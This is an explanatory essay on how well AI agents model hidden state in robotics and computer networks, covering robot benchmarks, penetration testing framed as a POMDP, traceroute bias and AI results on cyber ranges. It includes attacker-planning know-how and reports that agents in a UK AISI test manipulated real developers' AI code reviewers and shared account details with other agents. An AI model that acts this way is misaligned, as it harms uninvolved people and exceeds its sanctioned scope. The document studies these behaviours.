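Developers usually collect data that include actions by having a person steer the robot by remote control. An interview in Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, describes operators performing a task hundreds of times before a model learns it. At one minute each, half a million demonstrations would take one full-time operator about four years. MLE-World, described earlier, learned from about that many records of computer programs, which machines can run and record unattended.

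Demonstrations help even a general-purpose model. In one set of simulated humanoid tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 70.8% to 90.8% when it had access to recorded demonstrations beforehand, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The benefit shrank as the tasks became less like the recordings.

Simulators can supply practice more cheaply, but they only approximate friction, soft materials and contact between surfaces. A robot may learn a movement that works only because of those approximations, and then fail in the real world. Roboticists call this the gap between simulation and reality. One common remedy is to vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random, in the hope that the real values fall within the range the robot has practised on. Google DeepMind has also used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated scenes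 from images of real ones and generate thousands of variations, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西.

Simulation can also overstate a model's ability by giving it extra time. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the model's success rate on RoboDojo, a difficult simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, roughly tripled to 81.9% when it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The gain came largely from noticing and correcting mistakes. In tests on eight configurations of real robots, extra steps were much harder to use because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time. By the time the model had decided what to do, its last camera image could be out of date.

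### Why software may be harder to predict

Several computer scientists have argued that software is harder to understand than the physical world. David Parnas argued this in 1985, after resigning from a US government advisory panel on missile-defence software. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, he observed that a conventional physical product has infinitely many states, but continuous functions describe its behaviour. Within its normal operating range, a small change in input produces a small change in output, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between.

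Suppose a shelf sags by at most $L$ millimetres for each extra kilogram, and engineers test it at loads $h$ kilograms apart. Every load in the tested range is within $h/2$ of a tested one, so the sag $f$ at any load $x$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(x_{\text{tested}})| \le \frac{Lh}{2}$$

With $L = 0.1$ and a test every 10 kilograms, the result for any load in the range is within half a millimetre of the result at the nearest test. Programs have no such guarantee. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers can give a correct answer for one pair and a wrong answer for the next, and there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

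Edsger Dijkstra drew the same contrast in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988), where he warned that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. Take a shop that sends its warehouse an order as the digits 240315113275. Each quantity comes after a digit that gives its length. The program reads 2 and takes the next two digits, 40, as the first quantity. Then it reads 3 and takes 151, and so on. Computers normally store the character "2" as 00110010 and "3" as 00110011, so flipping one bit turns the first digit into a 3. The program then reads:

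| Product | Original order | Order after one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 403 |
| Second | 151 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 75 | 275 |

Every quantity is now wrong, although only one bit changed and all the later digits arrived intact. The program reports no error because the altered string is also a valid order. Many real file formats and network protocols mark lengths in a similar way.

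The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that software is hard partly because much of its complexity is arbitrary. Physicists can expect to find simple principles beneath the complexity they study, but much of the complexity in software comes from the many institutions and older systems that a program has to fit. An agent can roughly predict how an unfamiliar cup will fall from how other objects fall, but it can't work out from general principles which date format a particular bank's computer requires, so it has to look that up or find out by trying.

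These arguments count against the idea that rougher predictions are good enough in software. They are weaker as a comparison with robotics, because physical contact is discontinuous too. The soapy plate slips at 12.2 newtons and stays put at 12.4, and a robot's hand spends much of its working time near such thresholds. Software engineers also deliberately limit the damage from small errors. If the shop added a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message, the warehouse could detect the flipped bit and request the order again. Parnas was also concerned with whether anyone could trust an entire defence system that nobody could test under realistic conditions. An agent needs much less assurance if it can run a program and look at the result.

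### Robot results in late 2026

Until recently, most robots that handled objects relied on specialised models. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's latest, which the company tested on more than 200 tasks. 智东西 gives success rates for some of them:

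| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

Google DeepMind also tested the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into the right containers. One model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

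This was a proof of concept on one narrow task, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the line moved. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and errors are independent, the robot would get all ten brackets in a set right only about 66% of the time. The result is still good evidence that a robot can do useful work outside a laboratory.

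General-purpose language models now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting parts onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

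Results on real robots are lower but improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model in this test to unfold a T-shirt, after earlier models had failed 143 times. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots, but notes that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

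LeCun's remark in April 2026 that present systems are "completely helpless" in the physical world is therefore out of date, but these systems are still slow. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took about nine to ten times as long as specialised models on most of the benchmarks compared, and that a real task could take around 20 minutes.

### What still holds robots back

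Poor world models are only one possible explanation for the dishwasher results. A robot can also fail because it misjudges what it sees, moves clumsily, lacks a suitable hand or has had too little practice. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, lists the usual objections to letting language models control robots directly: they respond too slowly, have poor spatial intelligence, and do not understand causes and physics well enough. He thinks newer models are starting to overcome all of these.

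Experiments that divide the work between two models help to separate the causes. The Galbot Team paired GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a smaller vision-language-action model. On ten RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 26% of the time alone and 48% with the smaller model, which supplied 85.6% of the movements. In published results, the smaller model alone succeeded about 16% of the time on the same mixture of tasks. A separate test with simulated five-fingered hands gave points for partial progress. The average scores out of 100 were 16.6 for GPT-6 Astra, 44.2 for the smaller model and 61.6 for the pair. GPT-6 Astra intervened in about 12% of the steps, most often after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement.

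This pattern suggests that the language model could often identify what should happen next and detect when something had gone wrong, but could not produce the finger movements itself. It had little trouble with simpler movements. On another set of tasks, mostly picking up objects with one arm, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials alone and 46 with help from the smaller model.

Slow responses explain only part of models' difficulty with movement. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between decisions, and still none of their models got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. But several could write a short Python program that kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Writing such a program requires some knowledge of how the body responds to forces, even if the model cannot apply that knowledge one movement at a time. In the same study, from July 2026, models controlling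 an arm directly completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. By October, GPT-6 Astra scored close to perfect on related tasks, though it had demonstrations to study and was allowed extra steps.

Better hardware would help, but more training data can sometimes substitute for it. The expert Scientific American interviewed had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations.

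Some of the remaining failures look like failures of world modelling. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that the model could lose track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open, and often could not work out why an attempt had failed. Berman and colleagues had models steer a four-legged robot to a visible goal while invisible walls blocked the direct route. A ready-made controller handled the walking, yet Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor, Opus 4.7, only 3%. Similar errors occur in software. The agent described earlier, which kept changing a mail server's routing settings, had also misjudged why its attempts were failing.

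How much of the gap counts as world modelling depends partly on the definition. A controller that squeezes a soapy plate harder than a dry one makes a prediction about friction, even if it doesn't represent friction explicitly. On the broad definition used here, language models have a fairly good coarse model of physical tasks but a poor fine-grained model of contact and timing. A specialised controller can supply the fine-grained predictions, much as a copy of a program can supply predictions to a software agent.

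This kind of borrowing also weakens the barrier between the digital and physical worlds. Isola points out that a language model running in a data centre could control any internet-connected robot without hardware changes. He expects such robots to be less reliable than dedicated systems for now. He also warns that the connection could be vulnerable to hacking, in which case an intruder with software skills would not need to build or train a robot.

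## Hidden state and topology in computer networks

A robot's camera captures most of a kitchen in a single image. A program on one computer in an office network can read that computer's address and settings, but it learns about the other machines mainly by sending messages and waiting for replies. According to *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), human testers also discover the topology piece by piece and know nothing about a machine's configuration until they scan it.

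Suppose an agent starts on the receptionist's computer in an office with 20 machines, without administrator permissions. It sends a message to another address and gets no reply. There may be no machine at that address, the machine may ignore messages from unknown senders, or a firewall, which blocks some kinds of traffic, may have dropped the message. The agent usually can't read the firewall's rules, so it has to infer them from which messages fail to arrive. Permissions are also hard to see, so the agent may find a shared folder without knowing who else can open it.

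Modern network equipment sends most messages only towards their recipients, so the agent also misses nearly everything other people are doing. A security team can copy traffic from the network equipment without sending anything to the machines it watches, so monitoring may be invisible to the agent. An operator starts with much more information, such as a list of machines and the firewall rules. But Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, points out that even a company's own testing tool cannot keep track of every machine's configuration when individual users maintain the machines.

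### Counting states and updating beliefs

Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts matter about each of the 20 machines, such as whether it runs a web server. As with the network of 50 machines described earlier, the number of possible states is enormous:

$$2^{20 \times 10} = 2^{200} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$$

This number makes the problem look harder than it is. If the facts are independent, the agent can store one probability for each of the 200 facts, and 200 reliable answers would remove all its uncertainty. In real networks, the facts are seldom independent. If one machine lacks last month's security update, other machines maintained by the same person probably lack it too. These connections make the belief state harder to write down, but they also let the agent learn about many machines by examining one.

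Silence is a much weaker kind of answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a machine exists at some address, and that a machine there would stay silent 30% of the time. An empty address is always silent. If no reply comes, the probability that the machine exists is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 1} = \frac{0.18}{0.58} \approx 0.31$$

The lack of a reply has roughly halved the probability that the machine is there, but it is still almost one in three. A genuine reply would have raised it to 100%.

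Whether a second message would help depends on why the first got no reply. If messages go missing at random, a second failure to get a reply lowers the probability to about 12%. If a firewall rule blocks this kind of message, the second will be blocked too, and the probability stays at 31% however many times the agent tries. The agent therefore needs to model why machines don't reply as well as how often this happens. It might learn more by sending the same message from a machine on the other side of the firewall.

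### Penetration testing as a POMDP

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013) treats penetration testing as a POMDP, the standard model of acting with hidden state. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann wanted to improve on a commercial tool that scanned the whole network first and then planned as if the most likely configuration were the true one. The scans took time, created a lot of traffic and still left some uncertainty.

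In the POMDP, the state records which machines the tester controls or can reach, what software the others run, and what has crashed. Even one simple machine has quite a few states. Sarraute and colleagues give an example with two programs that might have a known flaw and a protective setting that defeats attacks on both. Each program may be absent, present and safe, or present and vulnerable, and the setting may be on or off. That makes

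$$3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$$

configurations. Two more states, for having taken control of the machine and for having given up, bring the total to 20. Twenty such machines would have $18^{20}$ combined configurations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$.

The tester can scan a machine, attack it or give up. Every scan and attack takes time, and the model can add a separate penalty for the risk of detection. The result depends only on the target's configuration, so repeating an action through the same firewall reveals nothing new. If the firewall blocks the action, the tester observes nothing.

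The tester's initial belief comes from the previous test. In the example, the tester knew the machine's exact configuration 30 days ago, when both programs were vulnerable and the protective setting was off. Someone may have changed any of these since then, and in the model, the probability that the protection is now on is more than 70%.

A successful attack earns 100 points, and every action loses 10. After a scan shows that the first program is running, an attack on the second has about a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is $0.2 \times 100 - 10 = 10$ points. But if the tester has already attacked the first program and failed, the failure suggests that the protection is on. The chance for the second then drops to about 5% and the expected value to $-5$, so the best policy is to give up on this machine.

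Hoffmann shows what goes wrong if a simpler model leaves out the hidden state and gives each attack a fixed probability of success. Suppose an attack works on 30% of machines of a certain type. The simpler model treats every attempt as a new roll of the dice, so it predicts that ten attempts on the same machine will succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

In fact the machine either has the flaw or doesn't, so the chance is still 30% after ten attempts. Hoffmann suggests allowing each attack only once per machine. That removes the absurd prediction, but the simpler model still doesn't account for the fact that when one attack fails, a related attack will probably fail too.

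The full POMDP was practical for only a handful of machines. To handle larger networks, Sarraute and colleagues relied on the fact that companies usually divide their networks into groups of machines separated by firewalls. Their method solves a POMDP for one machine at a time and combines the results. If the only way into one part of the network is through another, the method calculates the inner part's value first and adds it to the reward for breaking into the outer part. If there are several routes, it compares them one by one. These shortcuts can underestimate but never overestimate what an attacker could achieve.

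On networks small enough to solve both ways, the combined plans were on average 1.96% worse than the full POMDP's, and at most 14.1% worse. The average loss grew with the number of machines and reached 4.37% for six. With about 100 machines and 100 possible attacks, the method took less than 37 seconds, but there was no exact solution to compare its plans with.

The method also assumes that the tester knows the topology and all the firewall rules. That is reasonable for a company testing its own network, but Hoffmann says it is clearly unrealistic for an outside attacker. Twenty machines form 380 ordered pairs, and in each pair the first machine may or may not be able to contact the second, so there are $2^{380}$ possible topologies, or about $2.5 \times 10^{114}$. Hoffmann still recommends keeping the assumption, because reasoning about the probabilities of different topologies is so complex.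 He wrote that the question of how to choose a realistic initial belief was "still wide open".

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, also treat penetration testing by language-model agents as a POMDP, in which topology, software versions and firewall rules are hidden until the agent probes for them. These agents usually keep notes in text rather than explicit probabilities. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, this can be an advantage when a failed attack locks an account or crashes a server, because a language model can ignore the parts of its notes that are no longer true. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic, because agents also lose track of early facts that are still true and important. Text may also be a poor record of fast-changing traffic. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*,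 give this as one reason the agents they tested failed every task that involved intercepting traffic in real time.

### Inferring a network's topology

Anyone without the owner's map has to infer the topology. Researchers who study the Internet have the same problem on a larger scale. Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues explain in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* that nobody can directly query the physical connections between routers, the machines that pass traffic from one network to another. Researchers therefore rely on route tracing. Every message carries a counter, which each router lowers by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the message and normally returns an error report. A counter that starts at 1 reveals the first router on the route, one that starts at 2 reveals the second, and so on.

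A map made this way can be badly wrong even if every report is accurate. For example, if five routers are each linked directly to the other four, the network has ten links. Traces from router A to the others take the direct routes and reveal only A's four links. On the map, A therefore looks like a hub, and the other routers appear to have one link each. Adding traces from router B reveals three more links, but three are still missing.

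Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2002), in *Sampling Biases in IP Topology Measurements*, found the same effect in a simulated random network of 100,000 nodes with an average of 15 links each. They traced the shortest routes from one node to 1,000 others and mapped the links along those routes. Most nodes in the full network had close to the average number of links, but on the map most had very few and a small number had many. The traces had passed through a fairly typical set of nodes but missed most of the links of those far from the starting point. Using ten starting points did not solve the problem. Several well-known maps of the Internet also showed strong signs of this bias.

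Achlioptas and colleagues then proved that this bias can create apparent hubs even in networks where every node has the same number of links. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) reports that later experiments led some researchers to think the bias is unimportant with enough starting points, at least for telling whether a network has hubs. But an intruder often has only one starting point.

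Individual reports can also mislead. A router usually has a different address for each of its connections, so it may appear on a map as several routers. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle, in *Mathematics and the Internet*, describe a comparison between the true map of a research network and one inferred from traces. The numbers of links per router on the two maps had little in common. Some scientists had concluded from such traces that the Internet depended on a few giant hubs and that attacking them would be devastating. Willinger and colleagues call this a myth. Engineers had good reason to doubt that such hubs existed in the core of the Internet, because a router can process only a limited number of messages at once.

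Many of the false hubs came from tunnels, which carry messages across part of a network without lowering the counter that route tracing uses. The routers inside never appear, so those at the two ends seem to be neighbours. Huddleston, Luckie and Marder (2025), in *Replication*, found that these invisible tunnels hide an average of 5.7 routers each. Invisible tunnels made up 16.5% of the tunnels found in 2019, and their share has stayed about the same since. Replies sometimes reveal a tunnel. For example, the outward route may seem to have three steps while the counter on the reply has fallen by six. But this is only a clue, because replies often return by a different route (*Martians Among Us*, 2025).

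Missing replies are a problem here too. *Beyond the Next Hop* (2026) examined traffic to addresses whose announced routes had failed a security check. When there was no alternative route, 74.9% of the traces were inconclusive, because the traffic might have stopped or might have continued through routers that did not reply. The researchers repeated 55,813 traces after the routes for 25 blocks of addresses became valid. The traffic then went further, which suggests that silent routers had not been the main problem the first time.

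An office network is far smaller than the Internet, and an intruder who needs only one route to a database can ignore most of the network. But wherever the intruder starts, links that don't lie on a route from that machine remain hidden, so failing to find a route to the database is poor evidence that none exists. Someone with the network equipment's configuration files starts with much better information, provided the files are up to date.

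### No view of the whole system at one instant

Even an operator who can read every machine can't read them all at exactly the same moment. Suppose server A holds $100 of a company's money and server B holds $50. An agent reads A's balance, A then sends $20 to B, and the agent reads B's balance after the money has arrived. It finds $100 and $70, a total of $170. If the agent had read B before the transfer and A after it, it would have found $50 and $80, a total of $130. Every reading was correct, but the company had $150 throughout.

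Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, showed how to get a consistent total without stopping the system or giving its parts a shared clock. One server records its own state and, before sending anything else, sends a message called a marker to each server it communicates with. Every other server does the same when it receives its first marker. After recording its own state, each server also records any messages that arrive from another server before that server's marker does. These messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken, so the total has to include them.

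Here is how this works for the two servers:

| Event | A's balance | B's balance | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A records its balance and sends a marker | $100 | $50 | A has $100 |
| A sends $20 to B | $80 | $50 | |
| B sends $10 to A | $80 | $40 | |
| A receives the $10 | $90 | $40 | $10 was on its way to A |
| B receives the marker, records its balance and sends a marker back | $90 | $40 | B has $40 |
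| B receives the $20 | $90 | $60 | |
| A receives B's marker | $90 | $60 | |

The snapshot shows $100 at A, $40 at B and $10 on its way, which gives the correct total of $150. Yet the system was never in this state, because A sent its $20 before B sent the $10. The state would have occurred if B had sent its $10 first. Chandy and Lamport proved that a snapshot always shows a state that the system could have passed through between the start and end of the recording.

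This is enough to detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. In a deadlock, for example, two programs each wait for the other and neither can continue. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, the programs are still stuck when the operator reads it. A snapshot is less useful for checking whether a server is overloaded now, since the load may have changed while the markers were travelling.

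The method requires all the servers to cooperate, and it assumes that messages between any two of them arrive without errors and in order. An operator can install software that meets these conditions, but an intruder generally has to combine readings taken at different times and allow for what may have changed in between.

### Comparison with physical environments

Robots also have to act on incomplete information, and their surroundings can also change while their sensors are pointed elsewhere. Chandy and Lamport compared their problem to photographing migrating birds that fill a sky too large for one picture. But physical surroundings have some regularities that make hidden facts easier to guess.

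Physical objects usually persist, so a robot can safely assume that a cup hidden behind a cereal box is still there. A cloud service, by contrast, may start a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and delete it a few minutes later, after which another machine may receive its address.

In the physical world, nearness is a good guide to what affects what. A robot that bumps into a table mainly has to account for the things on it. In a network, a server in Frankfurt may stop working because of a database in Singapore, yet have no connection to the machine directly above it in the rack. It can even be hard to tell where a machine is. *Locating and Enumerating Anycast* (2026) uses reply times to identify routers close to a given site, but two routers that both pass this test may be about 600 kilometres apart.

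A robot's camera image contains millions of measurements, so it may reveal a puddle that the robot had no reason to look for. A server's reply typically answers one narrow question, and an agent has to suspect that something might be there before it can ask. The query may also be logged, whereas looking at an object does not normally alert anyone. Operators can partly overcome this limited view by having every machine send regular measurements to one place, but an intruder would first need access to that system.

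Networks have an important advantage over the physical world in that many observations of them are exact. A robot can only estimate a cup's position, but an agent with permission to read a server's list of installed software gets the precise version numbers. Even an ambiguous result can be reliable. Hoffmann describes a scan that gives the same result for two versions of Windows but rules out the other versions. Repeating the scan will not produce a different result unless the machine has changed.

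An agent in a network therefore has to correct less for measurement error than one in the physical world, but it has to do more to choose what to query and to judge when an earlier answer is out of date. Exact answers are also an advantage only if they are true, and a defender can set up a decoy that reports a precise version number for software it doesn't run.

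## How AI agents perform in network intrusion tests

In an intrusion test, an agent gets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and has to work out much of the network's hidden state along the way. Earlier agents often learned something useful and then lost it. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems built on language models. Two researchers independently sorted the failures into types and then settled their disagreements:

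| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or badly written command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgotten context | 18% |
| Early commitment to one route | 16% |
| Poor balance between exploring and acting | 12% |
| Failure to link the stages of an attack | 12% |

Developers can often fix the first two types, which account for 42% of the failures. When Deng and colleagues gave one system better documentation for its tools, its success rate on 104 web-security tasks rose from 27% to 38%. In the other 58% of failures, the agent used its tools successfully but planned badly or lost track of the state. For instance, an agent might find a password while exploring, forget it, and later fail to log in.

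Only some of that 58% comes from failing to keep track of the environment. An agent that forgets a password, or completes each stage but can't connect them, has lost part of its record of the state. Those two types make up 30% of the failures. The other 28% are mistakes about where to direct effort. Some agents pursued one route before looking for easier ones, while others kept exploring and never acted on what they found. Deng and colleagues think agents make these mistakes because they cannot judge how difficult a route will be, such as whether it needs 3 steps or 30. That judgement is also a prediction about the environment, and a scaffold designed to supply it reduced these failures.

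Longer tasks produced more of the planning and memory failures. On the web tasks, which usually take one to three steps, better tools could resolve 68% of failures. On a mock company network of five Windows machines, where a successful attack has to link five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of tools. No system took control of more than two of the five machines, even with GPT-5 and with only the best of three attempts counted.

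Agents of this period also struggled when they had to act quickly. The six systems that Huang and colleagues tested in 2025 failed every task that involved intercepting traffic in real time. Some of these failures came from a wrong model of the network, because the agents tried methods that its settings had already ruled out. But the researchers also blamed the agents' inability to react in less than a second or to do several things at once. A slow language model has the same problem when a robot is losing its balance, so the need to react quickly is not limited to the physical world.

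### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Deng and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove the planning failures and that fully autonomous penetration testing was still distant. Over the following months, results improved quickly on cyber ranges, simulated networks for training or testing attackers and defenders.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The designers deliberately left a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in a test reported in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and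 a newer version in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A small improvement at each step could produce a jump from three successes to six. Suppose that all 32 steps must go right and that errors are independent. The success rates for a single step would then be

$$0.3^{1/32} \approx 0.963 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.6^{1/32} \approx 0.984$$

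The agent would only have to cut its uncorrected errors from 3.7% of steps to 1.6%. This helps explain how agents that lost track of long tasks at the start of the year could complete many of them a few months later.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The network follows many standard security practices, and nobody planted a way in. AISI published its results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026:

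| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than the help public users would get. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the results came out.

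Deng and colleagues had claimed that current models could not carry out novel attacks that require creative reasoning. In Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

### What Zero Energy lacked

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no defenders watching for intruders and responding during the attack. It also had no cloud systems or real users, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, and it was smaller than most company networks. A smaller network gives an intruder fewer ways in but also less to explore, so it is unclear whether the size made the task easier. The lack of users removed a source of hidden change. In an office, someone may turn off a computer or change a password while the agent is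 working, and the agent may not find out until its next action fails.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting past the outer defences. The test is therefore much better evidence that they can find their way through a network once inside than that they can break in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

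Thesis9 also reports AISI's view that the results are a minimum estimate of the models' abilities. That is reasonable for this range, since different instructions or more computing time could improve performance. But the models might do worse on a company's live network, where they would have to deal with what Zero Energy left out.

### Attacks on real software

A simulated company may contain mistakes that a real one would not, so tests on real products are a useful check. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, runs one called FrontierCyber. It gives a model a security objective on current software or hardware, such as gaining access that it should not have, without planting a flaw. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them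 to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and outside the elite tier, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the easy ones. Irregular's expectations were therefore a poor guide to which challenges are difficult for these models. Neither model solved any elite challenges, but that tier contains only seven, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would solve none of them about 21% of the time, so the zero scores are limited evidence that the models can't solve challenges at this level.

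GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and one in the part of a common browser that runs code from websites. Irregular had switched off a protective layer around that code, so the browser flaw would not be enough to take over the browser in ordinary use, when that layer is on.

Irregular also reports that the model did not succeed against any fully hardened target, although AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened. These findings may not conflict, because an intruder can break into a network by combining a few small mistakes across its many programs and settings. A single product that experts have carefully protected may offer no such combination. The Zero Energy result does not show that these models can break into anything.

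### Mistaking real people for part of a test

An agent can be highly skilled with software and still be badly wrong about its surroundings. In another AISI exercise, seven models made 122 attempts on two ranges. Unlike the agents in Zero Energy, these agents had internet access, so they could contact people outside the test.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a run in which the agent considered whether GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was real. It wrote that the site probably was. Yet it apparently still concluded that the developers it had found there were part of the exercise, and it tried to manipulate the AI assistants that might review its code for them. In another run, an agent published its own account details so that other agents taking the same test could use them.

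Whether a developer has agreed to take part in a test is not recorded anywhere the agent can look, so a network scan would not reveal it, though the agent could have asked. It is hard to know how far the agent's action resulted from a prediction error, because its written justification may not be the real cause of the action. Someone who wants to continue with a task can also find reasons to believe that it is allowed. But if the agent believed what it wrote, it misjudged the most important fact about the environment while handling the technical details well.

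### Memorised answers

Models sometimes do well on a test because its answers were in their training data, a problem called contamination. A model that has memorized how to exploit a particular flaw doesn't need to work out how the program behaves. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months.

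Memory may account for some of this difference, but probably not all. OpenAI used the new version because the original no longer distinguished between strong models, and the recent flaws may be harder to exploit. Researchers would need to compare results on old and new flaws of similar difficulty to separate the two explanations.

Contamination is a less serious problem for Zero Energy, because the models solved it the first time AISI used it and it had no planted route that someone could have described online. A model also could not have memorised the solution to a FrontierCyber challenge that required finding an unknown flaw. Familiarity may still have helped with some of the other challenges, which can be solved with known flaws.

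The models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about how companies set up their networks and how past intruders got in. This is general knowledge, and discounting it as contamination would be odd. Hoffmann found it hard to choose a realistic initial belief about a network, and this knowledge gives a language model something like one. For example, before the model examines an office's machines, it may already expect that the same person set up most of them in the same way.

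### Differences between runs

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even if nothing in the network has changed. On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, agents carry out multi-stage attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each scenario counts equally, GPT-6 Astra's average on those nine was about 66%, so it failed about a third of the time even on scenarios it could solve.

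Small numbers of runs also leave a lot of room for luck. The two versions of Mythos Preview, with 3 and 6 successes out of 10, may look very different. But if they were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. Stronger evidence for progress comes from Zero Energy, where one OpenAI model never succeeded and two later ones never failed in a completed run. Even so, twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. If its true success rate $p$ were 78%, it would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record:

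$$p^{12} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.78$$

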